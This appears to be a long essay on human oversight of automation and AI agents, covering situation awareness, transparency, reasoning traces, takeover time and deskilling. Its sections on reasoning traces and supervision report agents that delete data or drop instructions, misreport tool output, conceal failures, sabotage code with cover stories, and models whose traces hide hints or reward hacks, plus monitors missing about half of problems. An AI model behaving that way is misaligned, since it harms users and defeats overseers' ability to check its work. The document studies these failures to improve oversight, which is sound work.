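One common failure is **mode confusion**, in which the operator thinks the system is in one mode when it is in another. In 1992 an Airbus crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The pilots had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that controlled the rate of descent, so the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute. AI agents also have modes, such as only planning, asking before each change, or acting freely. Summer Yue believed her agent would ask before deleting her emails, but it had already dropped that instruction. Software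 can display a mode that the user selects from a menu, but it can't easily show whether an instruction typed into a conversation is still in effect, because no setting changes when the model drops it.

### Measuring situation awareness

Moens and colleagues examined 14 reviews of ways to measure situation awareness, which together covered at least 477 studies. The best-supported measure is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which researchers freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments and ask questions that have right and wrong answers. In the chatbot test, they could ask how many of each chatbot's answers are still in the file, why A has fewer, and which chatbot is likely to win.

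Across 152 studies, SAGAT detected the differences researchers expected between conditions 85.5% of the time. In the 64 studies that used it as intended, the figure was 94%. A technique in which people answer questions while the task continues detected them only 64% of the time. These figures may somewhat overstate how good SAGAT is, because a measure that found differences everywhere would score 100%. But SAGAT also predicted performance in most fields.

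Asking people to rate their own awareness is much easier but much less informative. Most studies found no significant correlation between self-ratings and the answers to factual questions. Moens and colleagues report an argument that the ratings reflect people's confidence and workload instead. People may also rate their awareness higher after a success, even if they had little idea what was going on. Eye tracking is more objective, but it measures only perception, since a person can look at a number without understanding it.

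To find out whether operators are following what an agent is doing, an employer should therefore pause the agent, cover the screen and ask them three factual questions. This would take a few minutes and reveal more than asking operators whether they are following it.

### Displays that show state, reasons and forecasts

Designers usually try to improve situation awareness by showing operators more about the system. Many of these **transparency displays** follow a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. Its levels, which correspond to Endsley's, cover the system's current state and aims, its reasons, and the outcomes it forecasts. For the chatbot test, a display could show how many answers are left in the file, which rule removed the others, and how the rule affects the ranking.

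*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments with such displays. Nine measured situation awareness, which improved in some and did not change in others.

The kind of information operators receive seems to matter. Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson studied licensed operators of nuclear power plants. Telling them which equipment had failed did not raise their situation awareness, but telling them why it had failed did, at least by their own ratings. In another experiment, an automated agent started up a whole plant while separate displays showed operators what it was doing. Their awareness did not improve, and they detected fewer irregularities in the plant. Perhaps the extra screens drew their attention away from the plant.

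Meta-analyses of this research differ on whether transparency improves performance. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation, moderately improved their speed, and increased their situation awareness and their dependence on the automation. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. "Transparency" covers anything from raw data to instructions about an algorithm, so an average across all these forms may not be informative.

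Showing operators how a system reached its recommendation may improve some decisions but not others. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) combined six experiments with very similar tasks. Participants chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission, and a program recommended one of them. A more detailed display showed how the program had scored each vehicle. People who saw it accepted more of the right recommendations, decided faster and reported a lower workload. But they did not reject more of the wrong ones, and they became more inclined to agree with the program in general.

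A display like this can improve overall results without catching a single extra error. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and an operator accepts 80% of its right answers and rejects 60% of its wrong ones. She makes the right decision in

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 76%

of cases. If a display leads her to accept 90% of the right answers, the figure rises to 84%. This is a real gain, because rejecting right answers wastes time or does harm. But she still lets through 40% of the errors, and an employer who bought the display to catch more of them has wasted the money.

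The result is striking because the display in Tatasciore and colleagues' two newest experiments showed the information people needed to find the errors. When the program overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, for instance, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the program's graph, so anyone who compared the two would have found the mistake. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, more transparency likewise did not help people reject wrong advice. Showing the program's confidence instead is unlikely to solve the problem. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, details of the program's reasoning improved people's decisions, but a statement of its confidence did not.

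Making a system more transparent adds less to operators' workload than one might expect. Only two of the studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed found an increase, and the researchers in one of them blamed the amount of text. When researchers used icons and graphs instead, as in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, workload fell. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation that tested displays for ships that avoid collisions automatically, found effects on situation awareness and performance but none on workload.

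Extra effort may not bother people much. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), participants whose awareness the researchers had increased worked harder but felt less frustrated and thought they had done better. But participants who had to interact with the system's measures of quality, instead of only looking at them, found the task more demanding and frustrating.

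Some designers would let operators open the detailed view when they need it. When Tatasciore and colleagues tried this, people opened it on only 41% of missions. They opened it more often when a mission looked difficult, but no more often when the screen marked it as high-risk, although mistakes on those missions cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice did not make their decisions more accurate. Most participants in this field have been students or other non-experts, and professionals might choose better. Still, if information matters most when the stakes are high, the display should probably show it automatically.

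### Explanations of single outputs

An explanation gives the operator reasons for one answer. Researchers long hoped that people would notice a wrong answer if the reasons given for it were bad, but the best-known test of this was discouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had 1,626 people either judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. An AI system about as accurate as the participants gave them its answer and its confidence, and some participants also got an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation could be highlighting of the words that had most influenced the system's answer. For the logic questions, it was a written argument.

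People helped by the AI system did better than people or the system alone, but showing them explanations did not significantly improve their results over showing only the system's answer and confidence. Explanations often helped people when the system was right and misled them when it was wrong, and these effects almost cancelled out. For example, if the system wrongly calls a review positive and highlights its opening praise, a hurried reader may never get to the complaint at the end.

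Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that the explanations in such experiments took too much work to check. Reading a long argument about a passage may take an operator as much effort as working through the passage itself. She then has little reason to check the argument, and can either do the task herself or accept the answer.

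They tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI system. In easy mazes, people followed wrong advice about equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, they followed it less often when it came with an explanation, and the reduction was greater when the explanation was easier to understand. People also followed wrong advice less often when they could earn more for a correct answer. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand or that concerned a hard maze.

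Together, these experiments suggest that an explanation helps an operator catch errors when it makes checking the answer easier than working it out again. If an AI system tells her that 8,633 is not a prime number, she could spend several minutes looking for factors. If it adds that 89 × 97 = 8,633, she can check with one multiplication. If it tells her that a loan applicant is risky because of his short employment history, she can confirm that the history is short, but she would have to assess the application herself to find out whether this makes him a bad risk.

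An operator can therefore read an explanation without verifying the answer. The agent in the chatbot test could truthfully explain that it had removed incomplete records to keep the data consistent, but the employee would learn nothing from this about the effect on the ranking. She could find the problem with a small table showing how many answers the agent had removed for each chatbot and the scores before and after.

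The earlier rule for when to check an output shows how much difference a quicker check can make. Suppose 5% of such tests contain a serious mistake, and the company loses 2,000 minutes of work if nobody catches it. Repeating the test takes the employee 180 minutes and always reveals the mistake. This saves 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 minutes on average, which is less time than the check takes, so it isn't worth doing. Checking the table takes only ten minutes and reveals 80% of mistakes, which saves 80 minutes on average, so she has good reason to do it.

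However, making a system's advice easy to check is not enough. Tatasciore and colleagues' participants could have found the program's mistakes by comparing a graph with a map, but they did not reject any more of its wrong advice. The program's recommendation was right four times out of five, so the comparison would usually only have confirmed it. Software should make such comparisons itself and mark any mismatch where it can.

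The operator also has to check that a statement applies to the case at hand. A source can support a statement that is wrong for a particular patient, which may be why some of the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment abandoned correct answers after checking the sources.

### Reasoning traces

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. This **reasoning trace** is tempting as an explanation because it looks like a record of the model's thinking. It can be very useful. If the agent writes that it will drop the incomplete records, the employee can object before it does. A trace may also reveal a false assumption, such as that both chatbots answered every question.

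But something can influence a model's answer without appearing in the trace. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, only 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39% of DeepSeek R1's mentioned it. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average, so operators should not assume that a longer trace is more complete.

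Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing a wrong answer when a hint pointed to it. The models learned to do this almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of their traces. All these models are now old, and the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

These results make a trace better evidence of a problem than of its absence. If an improper influence affects 20 of 100 answers and the model mentions it in a quarter of those cases, five traces reveal the influence and give the operator a good reason to reject the answer. Of the other 95 answers, 15 are also affected. A trace that doesn't mention the influence therefore lowers the chance of a problem only from 20% to about 16%, so the operator still has reason to check the answer.

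Operators may not treat an agent's traces and plans with enough caution. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers regarded a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The paper also warns that agents can misrepresent the output of their tools or write reports that conceal failures. An operator who wants to know what an agent did should therefore prefer a log that the surrounding software records automatically. If an agent deletes 100 records, its trace may show why it considered them dispensable, but the operator can confirm the deletion in the log.

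### More than anyone can read

Even an accurate log may be too long for an operator to read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents produced about 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, while an average adult reads about five. At 40 tokens per second, an operator could read about 13% of what one agent writes. Developers now often run several agents at once, and three was the most common number among the 14 developers Long and colleagues interviewed. If all three agents wrote without pause, the operator could read about 4% of their output.

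Operators have to know which parts of an agent's output to read, even though the agent pauses and they don't need to read all of it. This is difficult to tell from outside the system because deleting 100 records takes no more text than deleting a temporary file.

Long and colleagues built a dashboard that summarised what each agent was doing and showed which ones were waiting for an answer. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate, supervised one more agent at the busiest moment, and reported better situation awareness. But they did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting the agents when they intervened.

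With only 16 people, the study could have missed a modest improvement, but the result makes sense. A developer can see on a dashboard that an agent has finished, which is enough to give it more work, but she has to look at the code to decide whether the work is right. Long and colleagues recommend giving developers a quick way to get from the summary back to the evidence. A summary alone carries some risk, because someone who can keep up with more agents may take on more of them, and so have less time to look at what each one did.

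### Work beyond the operator's expertise

More time would not help an operator who lacks the knowledge to judge the work. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that companies often introduce AI to outperform human experts, and then appoint those same experts to oversee it. Bansal and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a person makes every mistake the AI system makes, and others besides, so she will never correct it by working out the answer herself. This case becomes more likely as the system gets better.

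The problem also affects experts who step slightly outside their field. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers rely too much on an agent when it writes in a programming language that is new to them. They may be more likely to do this than complete beginners, because so much of the code looks familiar.

Expert reviewers can struggle even when someone tells them where to look. Sun and colleagues made 500 small changes to the behaviour of existing software and had reviewers assess a written account of what each change did. The reviewers knew there was a change and had the relevant code in front of them. After two rounds of review, they had reached agreement on 468 of the 500. They agreed on a slightly smaller share of the requirements that the researchers had deleted from the software's documentation, 447 of 484. An operator who doesn't know whether there is anything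 to find has a much harder job.

Mathematics has a clear example of work that reviewers could not fully check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof depended on very long computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years, then reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of it. Hales and his colleagues spent the next decade rewriting the proof so that a program could check every step, and finished in 2014. The original calculations came from conventional software, but AI systems now write long proofs themselves, far faster than referees can read them.

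Lack of expertise matters less when an answer is much easier to check than to find. For example, an operator can confirm that 89 and 97 are factors of 8,633 by multiplying them, without knowing how the system found them. Lack of expertise matters most in work such as designing a study or a large program, where judging a choice requires roughly the same knowledge as making it.

### Work that looks right

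An operator with enough time and knowledge to check an AI system's work may still not check it if it looks convincing. People usually need effort and some knowledge of a subject to write fluently about it and give careful references, so readers have learned to treat both as signs of quality. A language model can produce both even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took the fluent style of ChatGPT's answers, or the mere presence of citations, as evidence of accuracy. They also cite research showing that users prefer and trust models that flatter them.

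Long and colleagues describe a more alarming study, in which over 100 developers worked with coding agents that sabotaged the code, and 94% of the developers failed to detect it. Even when a monitoring program displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts.

The researchers attributed 67% of the failures to minimal review of the code, 22% to a plausible cover story and 11% to trust built up through routine use, so persuasion was not the main reason. A cover story matters only to someone who has noticed and questioned something odd, and most of these developers had not. For operators who do notice a strange change, the safest habit is probably to test the agent's explanation of it, for example by removing the change and seeing what breaks.

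### Getting by with partial understanding

For Sterz and colleagues, however, operators understand enough if they recognise the risk and know how to respond. The employee in the chatbot test can do this without knowing how either chatbot works or reading the agent's code. She only needs to know that missing answers can distort a ranking. She can then tell the agent to score both chatbots again, counting missing answers as failures, and see whether the winner changes.

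This reply is strongest when people can name the danger in advance and a safe response is available. An operator who sees smoke coming from a machine can switch it off without knowing what is burning. The reply is weaker for AI agents doing open-ended work, because their most damaging choices may be ones nobody thought to mention. The employee won't ask for the second score if it never occurs to her that a chatbot might leave questions unanswered. And if she stopped the agent whenever she was unsure, she would lose most of its benefit.

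Narrowing the choices can also reduce what the operator has to understand. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that produce a set of possible answers, which contains the right one with a guaranteed probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system proceeds alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, people chose more accurately this way, and the operator no longer has to trust each answer. But the guarantee assumes that new cases resemble those the developers used to calibrate the system, and somebody has to keep checking that they do.

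Formal checks can replace even more of the operator's judgement. An operator can rely on a computer-checked proof without following its steps, but she must trust the checking program, which can be small enough for experts to examine thoroughly. She must also make sure that the proved statement means what she thinks it means. For example, a program proved never to send the same payment twice could still send a duplicate if the formal definition of "the same payment" excludes payments made a second apart.

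Ordinary software tests give much less protection, because they cover only the cases that somebody wrote down. All 500 changes that Sun and colleagues made passed the software's existing tests. In one example, a program that should have accepted only exact matches as correct also accepted answers with a similar meaning. The program still ran and produced a score, but the score measured something different. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers often assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. This assumes that whoever wrote the tests thought of everything important, but if an agent wrote both the code and the tests, no person may have considered what needed testing.

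The operator can also ask a second AI system to watch the first. Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors on records of real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor had to identify the decision that needed the user's attention. The researchers also developed a method that links each of the agent's actions to the request that led to it and the result that followed. Most models did better with this method than with the raw record, but none scored above 0.52 out of 1.

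A monitor like this could still save an operator a lot of reading, as long as she treats its findings as starting points. She should be much more careful when it reports nothing, since it may miss about half of what she would have objected to. The share it misses will depend on the model and the kind of work. An employer can estimate that share much as Sun and colleagues did, by making changes with known effects to a copy of the company's own software, confirming that the existing tests still pass, and counting how many of the changes the monitor reports.

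## Intervening in time and with enough skill

An operator who sees that something is wrong and understands why still has to correct it before it causes harm. She needs a working control, enough time to use it, and enough skill to take over the system's job or at least stop it safely.

### Adding up the seconds

An intervention has five steps. The operator notices the problem, works out what it is, chooses a response and carries it out, and the response then needs time to take effect. She succeeds only if

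notice + diagnose + choose + act + take effect ≤ time available.

Researchers have timed these steps most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, and then request that the driver take over. The **time budget** is the time from the request until the car would reach the obstacle, or other limit, if it kept its speed. **Takeover time** runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. It covers the first three steps and the start of the fourth.

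*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such takeovers. In the largest meta-analysis it cites, the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Experiments often give drivers 7 seconds to take over, which looks generous by comparison.

A driver with a 7-second budget has less than 7 seconds to respond, because the car also needs room to stop. A car travelling at 120 km/h covers 33 metres per second, so the obstacle is 233 metres away at the time of the takeover request. If the driver brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 8 metres per second every second, the car needs 69 metres to stop. At 120 km/h it would cover those 69 metres in 2.1 seconds, so the driver has to start braking within 4.9 seconds of the request.

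One of the experiments that Liang and colleagues list used this speed and this budget. Young drivers with no other task took over in an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic (standard deviation 0.97) and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic (1.17). Both averages are below 4.9 seconds, but takeover times are skewed because most drivers are fast and a few are very slow. If we assume a lognormal distribution, a common curve of this shape, about 2.5% of drivers would brake too late in light traffic and about 12% in heavy traffic. Heavy traffic therefore adds less than a second to the average but more than quadruples the estimated share of drivers who brake too late. It also makes it harder to steer around the obstacle instead.

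Average takeover times also differ between studies, from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, drivers needed 1.14 seconds on average, probably because many were test drivers who were already watching the road. It would be a serious mistake to use that figure to plan for customers who are watching films. According to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), tasks that occupy the eyes lengthen takeover time, while listening makes little difference.

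A driver can respond quickly and still respond badly. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites research showing that the quality of a takeover also depends on how well the driver understands the situation. Liang and colleagues report that the time drivers take to get physically ready, for instance by putting their hands on the wheel, hardly varies between situations, and that these movements may be mostly reflex. A car that checks only for hands on the wheel can't detect whether the driver also understands the situation.

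Giving drivers more warning helps, because each extra second lengthens takeover time by only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds and leaves the rest of that second for the later steps. In the example, a budget of 10 seconds instead of 7 would reduce the share of late drivers in heavy traffic from about 12% to about 2%. If the request comes much too early, though, drivers may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues would rather have the car predict how long each driver will need in each situation and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds, more than twice the takeover time.

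All this assumes that the system can predict when it will need help. Uber's software in Tempe determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before it happened. An operator in that position can't wait for the system to request help and has to notice the problem herself.

### Options that exist only on paper

Some controls can't be used in time by anyone, such as a stop button for an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds, as PocketOS's did. Since people can't get much faster, the remedy may be to slow the harm down. If the database service had kept deleted data for 30 days, somebody would have had that long to notice the deletion. When an action can't be undone, a delay before it takes effect also gives people time to intervene.

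An override can also fail after the operator has used it. Suppose the procedure lets a claims officer reject the system's decisions, but each rejection goes to a manager who has 40 of them to clear in a morning and nearly always restores the original decision. The officer will probably stop bothering to reject decisions, and may come to feel less responsible for the result. An auditor could discover this quite easily by following 20 overrides to the end and counting how many changed what happened to the customer.

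In other cases, the operator has real authority but no time to form an opinion. The best-known allegation of this kind concerns Lavender, a system that Israeli personnel reportedly used early in the Gaza war to mark suspected militants. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published a report based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the person was male.

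Such a check would catch the system's mistake if it had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a man who shared a militant's name or had been given the militant's old phone. According to the magazine, the system marked as many as 37,000 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review them all in about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of work. At an hour each, it would take about 20 years. So whoever sets the number of officers and the number of targets they must clear largely decides whether any of them can reject a target.

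The Israeli military denied the allegations. It said it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check how long the reviews took. The two accounts don't contradict each other on every point, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. Analysts could be required to examine each target independently and still spend only 20 seconds on it if nobody measures the time. Records of how long each review lasted, and how many targets the reviewers rejected, would settle much of the dispute.

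### Out of the loop

More time is also of limited use to an operator who has lost track of what the system was doing. People tend to be slower and make worse decisions after taking over a task they have only been watching. This is called the **out-of-the-loop problem**.

In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris ran an experiment with a simulated car-navigation task. An expert system gave participants different amounts of help, from none to making every decision for them. When the system failed and participants had to decide alone, those who had left every decision to it took longer. They also understood the situation less well, though they had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

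In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported conventional effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the results and calculated a correlation called Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if a measure rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and around 0 if it does neither consistently.

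| What the researchers measured | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the operator takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help people while it worked and to harm them when it failed. The researchers call this the **lumberjack effect**, because taller trees fall harder. Tau measures how consistent a trend is, not how large, so we can't tell from a value of −0.34 whether operators needed one more second or one more minute.

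The trade-off looked much steeper when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that included this change, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues therefore advised designers to leave some of the choosing to the operator if she may have to take over. The advice is sensible, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and both came from members of the same team. A newer experiment, *Impact of automation levels in different information processing stages* (2026), found a similar trade-off. Automating decisions and actions improved performance and reduced workload but lowered situation awareness.

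Jamieson and Skraaning, who tested displays with nuclear plant operators, doubt that any of this applies to real work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. Only one of those four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they then looked for the effect among expert operators in a full simulation of a nuclear plant and did not find it. By their measure, situation awareness even improved with more automation.

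Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation had tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant stuck while the software that guided operators through their procedures kept working. It would be odd if better guidance made people worse at handling a stuck valve. They also objected that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not what the readings were, and that the operators had reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

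Wickens and colleagues seem to be right about the valve, since the operators never had to manage without the software. But this means the effect has not been tested in this kind of work, and Wickens and colleagues concede that they do not know how widely it applies. This is even less certain for current AI. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, observes that the classic findings come from trained operators doing narrowly defined tasks, and that neither condition holds for generative AI. An employer would be prudent to expect some loss after a handover, and to measure it with its own staff instead of relying on a published figure.

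### Bainbridge's ironies

An operator who has lost track of what the system is doing can catch up by reading the log, but that won't help if she has lost the skill to intervene or never had it.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to leave operators less able to intervene. Designers automate whatever they can, and the operator is left mainly to watch the machine and take over when it can't cope. But skills decline without use, so an expert operator who has spent years watching may have become a beginner again. The operator's knowledge of the process suffers too, because people build such knowledge by acting and seeing the results. Yet operators have to take over just when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than ordinary operation. One of the ironies is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest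 investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

She added that the problem may not show up at first, because the first operators of an automated plant learned the job by hand and can rely on that knowledge for years, while their successors can't. Tests therefore need to cover both **deskilling**, where people lose a skill they had because a machine now does the task, and whether newcomers acquire the skill at all.

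### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from four Polish clinics that, at the end of 2021, introduced a colonoscopy tool that marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. From then on, doctors examined patients with or without the tool, depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

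A fall of that size would matter to patients, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of eligible colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long each examination took, which would have helped to check this.

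Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilling may have made AI look more useful than it is by worsening the unaided results it is compared with. That is possible, but a general change in workload or patients would also have lowered detection rates with and without AI.

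The fall was also much larger among the five women, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. Had the women's rate stayed the same, the overall fall would have been about two points instead of six. There is no obvious reason why AI would deskill women in particular, so it is more likely that some doctors or clinics had unusually high rates beforehand, which then fell back partly by chance, although the rate did fall at all four clinics.

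Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time is unlikely to explain their result, because the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months. But if so, three months of using AI would hardly have destroyed those skills either, which counts against the paper's own title. How hard a doctor looks can change in three months, and the researchers suggest that doctors used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. In that case, the problem is closer to complacency than to lost skill, and more practice may not be the remedy.

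A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

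| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After allowing for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group by the last phase. The trial wasn't randomised, however, and its results are also consistent with a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors. These doctors found no more with AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

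Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the effect may be temporary. That would only partly reassure a hospital, because a doctor who recovers after a few weeks without AI may still do badly on the day the system goes down.

Evidence from other clinics doesn't point to a general decline. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI did not decline, although the doctors may have improved with experience over so long a period. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found better results among doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six doctors. The search reported in *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence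 of deskilling in clinical work in only one study, the Polish one.

### Learning to program with AI

The evidence on newcomers is stronger, because researchers can assign learners to groups at random. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), 52 software developers did a learning task with or without AI and then took a test without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those who had used AI scored 17% lower and had not finished the task significantly faster. The difference in scores was 0.74 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 77% of the AI users did worse than the average developer who had worked without it. Developers who had handed the work over to the AI scored lowest.

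Other experiments have found smaller effects or none. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial with 275 programming students. Those with ChatGPT or an AI tutor did better on the exercise, but on a supervised test without AI they had learned about as much as those who had worked alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a trial with roughly a thousand school pupils, in which access to GPT-4 raised scores on mathematics practice problems by 48% but lowered scores in the later exam by 17%.

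These trials agree more on how misleading people's results with AI can be than on how much people learn. Anyone who judged the pupils' progress by their work with AI would have got it backwards. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's scores on logic puzzles while using AI similarly overestimated how well they did later without it. Those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute afterwards, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. But participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been weaker to begin with.

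How the AI helps also matters. *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 54 people who were learning algorithms to one of three kinds of AI help. Learners gained the most from a version that did not give complete solutions and had them write, run and debug the code themselves. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether even this version was better than learning without AI.

These people were failing to gain a skill, or gaining it more slowly, rather than losing one they already had. Bainbridge expected this of the second generation of operators. The experiments were also mostly short, and an operator may learn on the job what she missed in training. But if AI does the junior work from which people used to learn, it is not clear when she would learn it.

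### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these worries into one claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. The claim has several steps, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People who supervise agents do less of the work themselves | Hardly in doubt, since this is what agents are for |
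| Doing less of the work weakens their skill or keeps them from gaining it | Direct for learners; mixed for experts, as Budzyń and colleagues found a fall and Pedersen and colleagues did not |
| With less skill, they miss more of the agent's errors | Inferred from other tasks, where people with more knowledge judge outputs better |
| Developers train agents on their careless approvals, and the agents become harder to supervise | A hypothesis about what training could do |

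The second step concerns people who used AI rather than supervised it. A doctor who performs a colonoscopy with AI marks on the screen still handles the instrument and looks at the bowel. Someone who approves an agent's plan does much less, so she could lose more skill. She could also learn, because she sees far more finished work than she could produce herself. The colonoscopy studies can't show which effect is larger.

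Mitchell and colleagues also cite developers' accounts of losing touch with their code, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The accounts are worth taking seriously, but people judge their own abilities poorly, and brain connectivity during essay writing is a very indirect measure of the ability to spot a bad database command. The finding that 94% of developers missed sabotage by a coding agent shows that they supervised badly, but it doesn't show that they had once supervised better.

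Mitchell and colleagues present the last step, a feedback loop, only as a possibility. If developers train agents on users' approval, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that produce smooth, confident summaries. The mechanism is plausible, since people prefer models that flatter them. To establish the loop, someone would have to show that agents become harder to check when trained on approvals from tired people rather than alert ones.

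They also answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents change faster than people can adapt to them. These are fair reasons to expect more difficulty, but they aren't evidence of decline.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could randomly assign developers to spend six months either supervising agents or writing code by hand, then have both groups review the same agent's work, seeded with errors. Until someone runs this test, the slogan is best read as a warning. The case for keeping operators in practice doesn't depend on the slogan being true, because an operator who never learned the job can't take it over, whether or not supervision erodes skill.

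### Practising without the system

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift or, if that is impractical, train on a simulator. In a study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, ten minutes of manual control improved the detection of later failures, but this was within a single session, so it shows a benefit for attention more than for skill.

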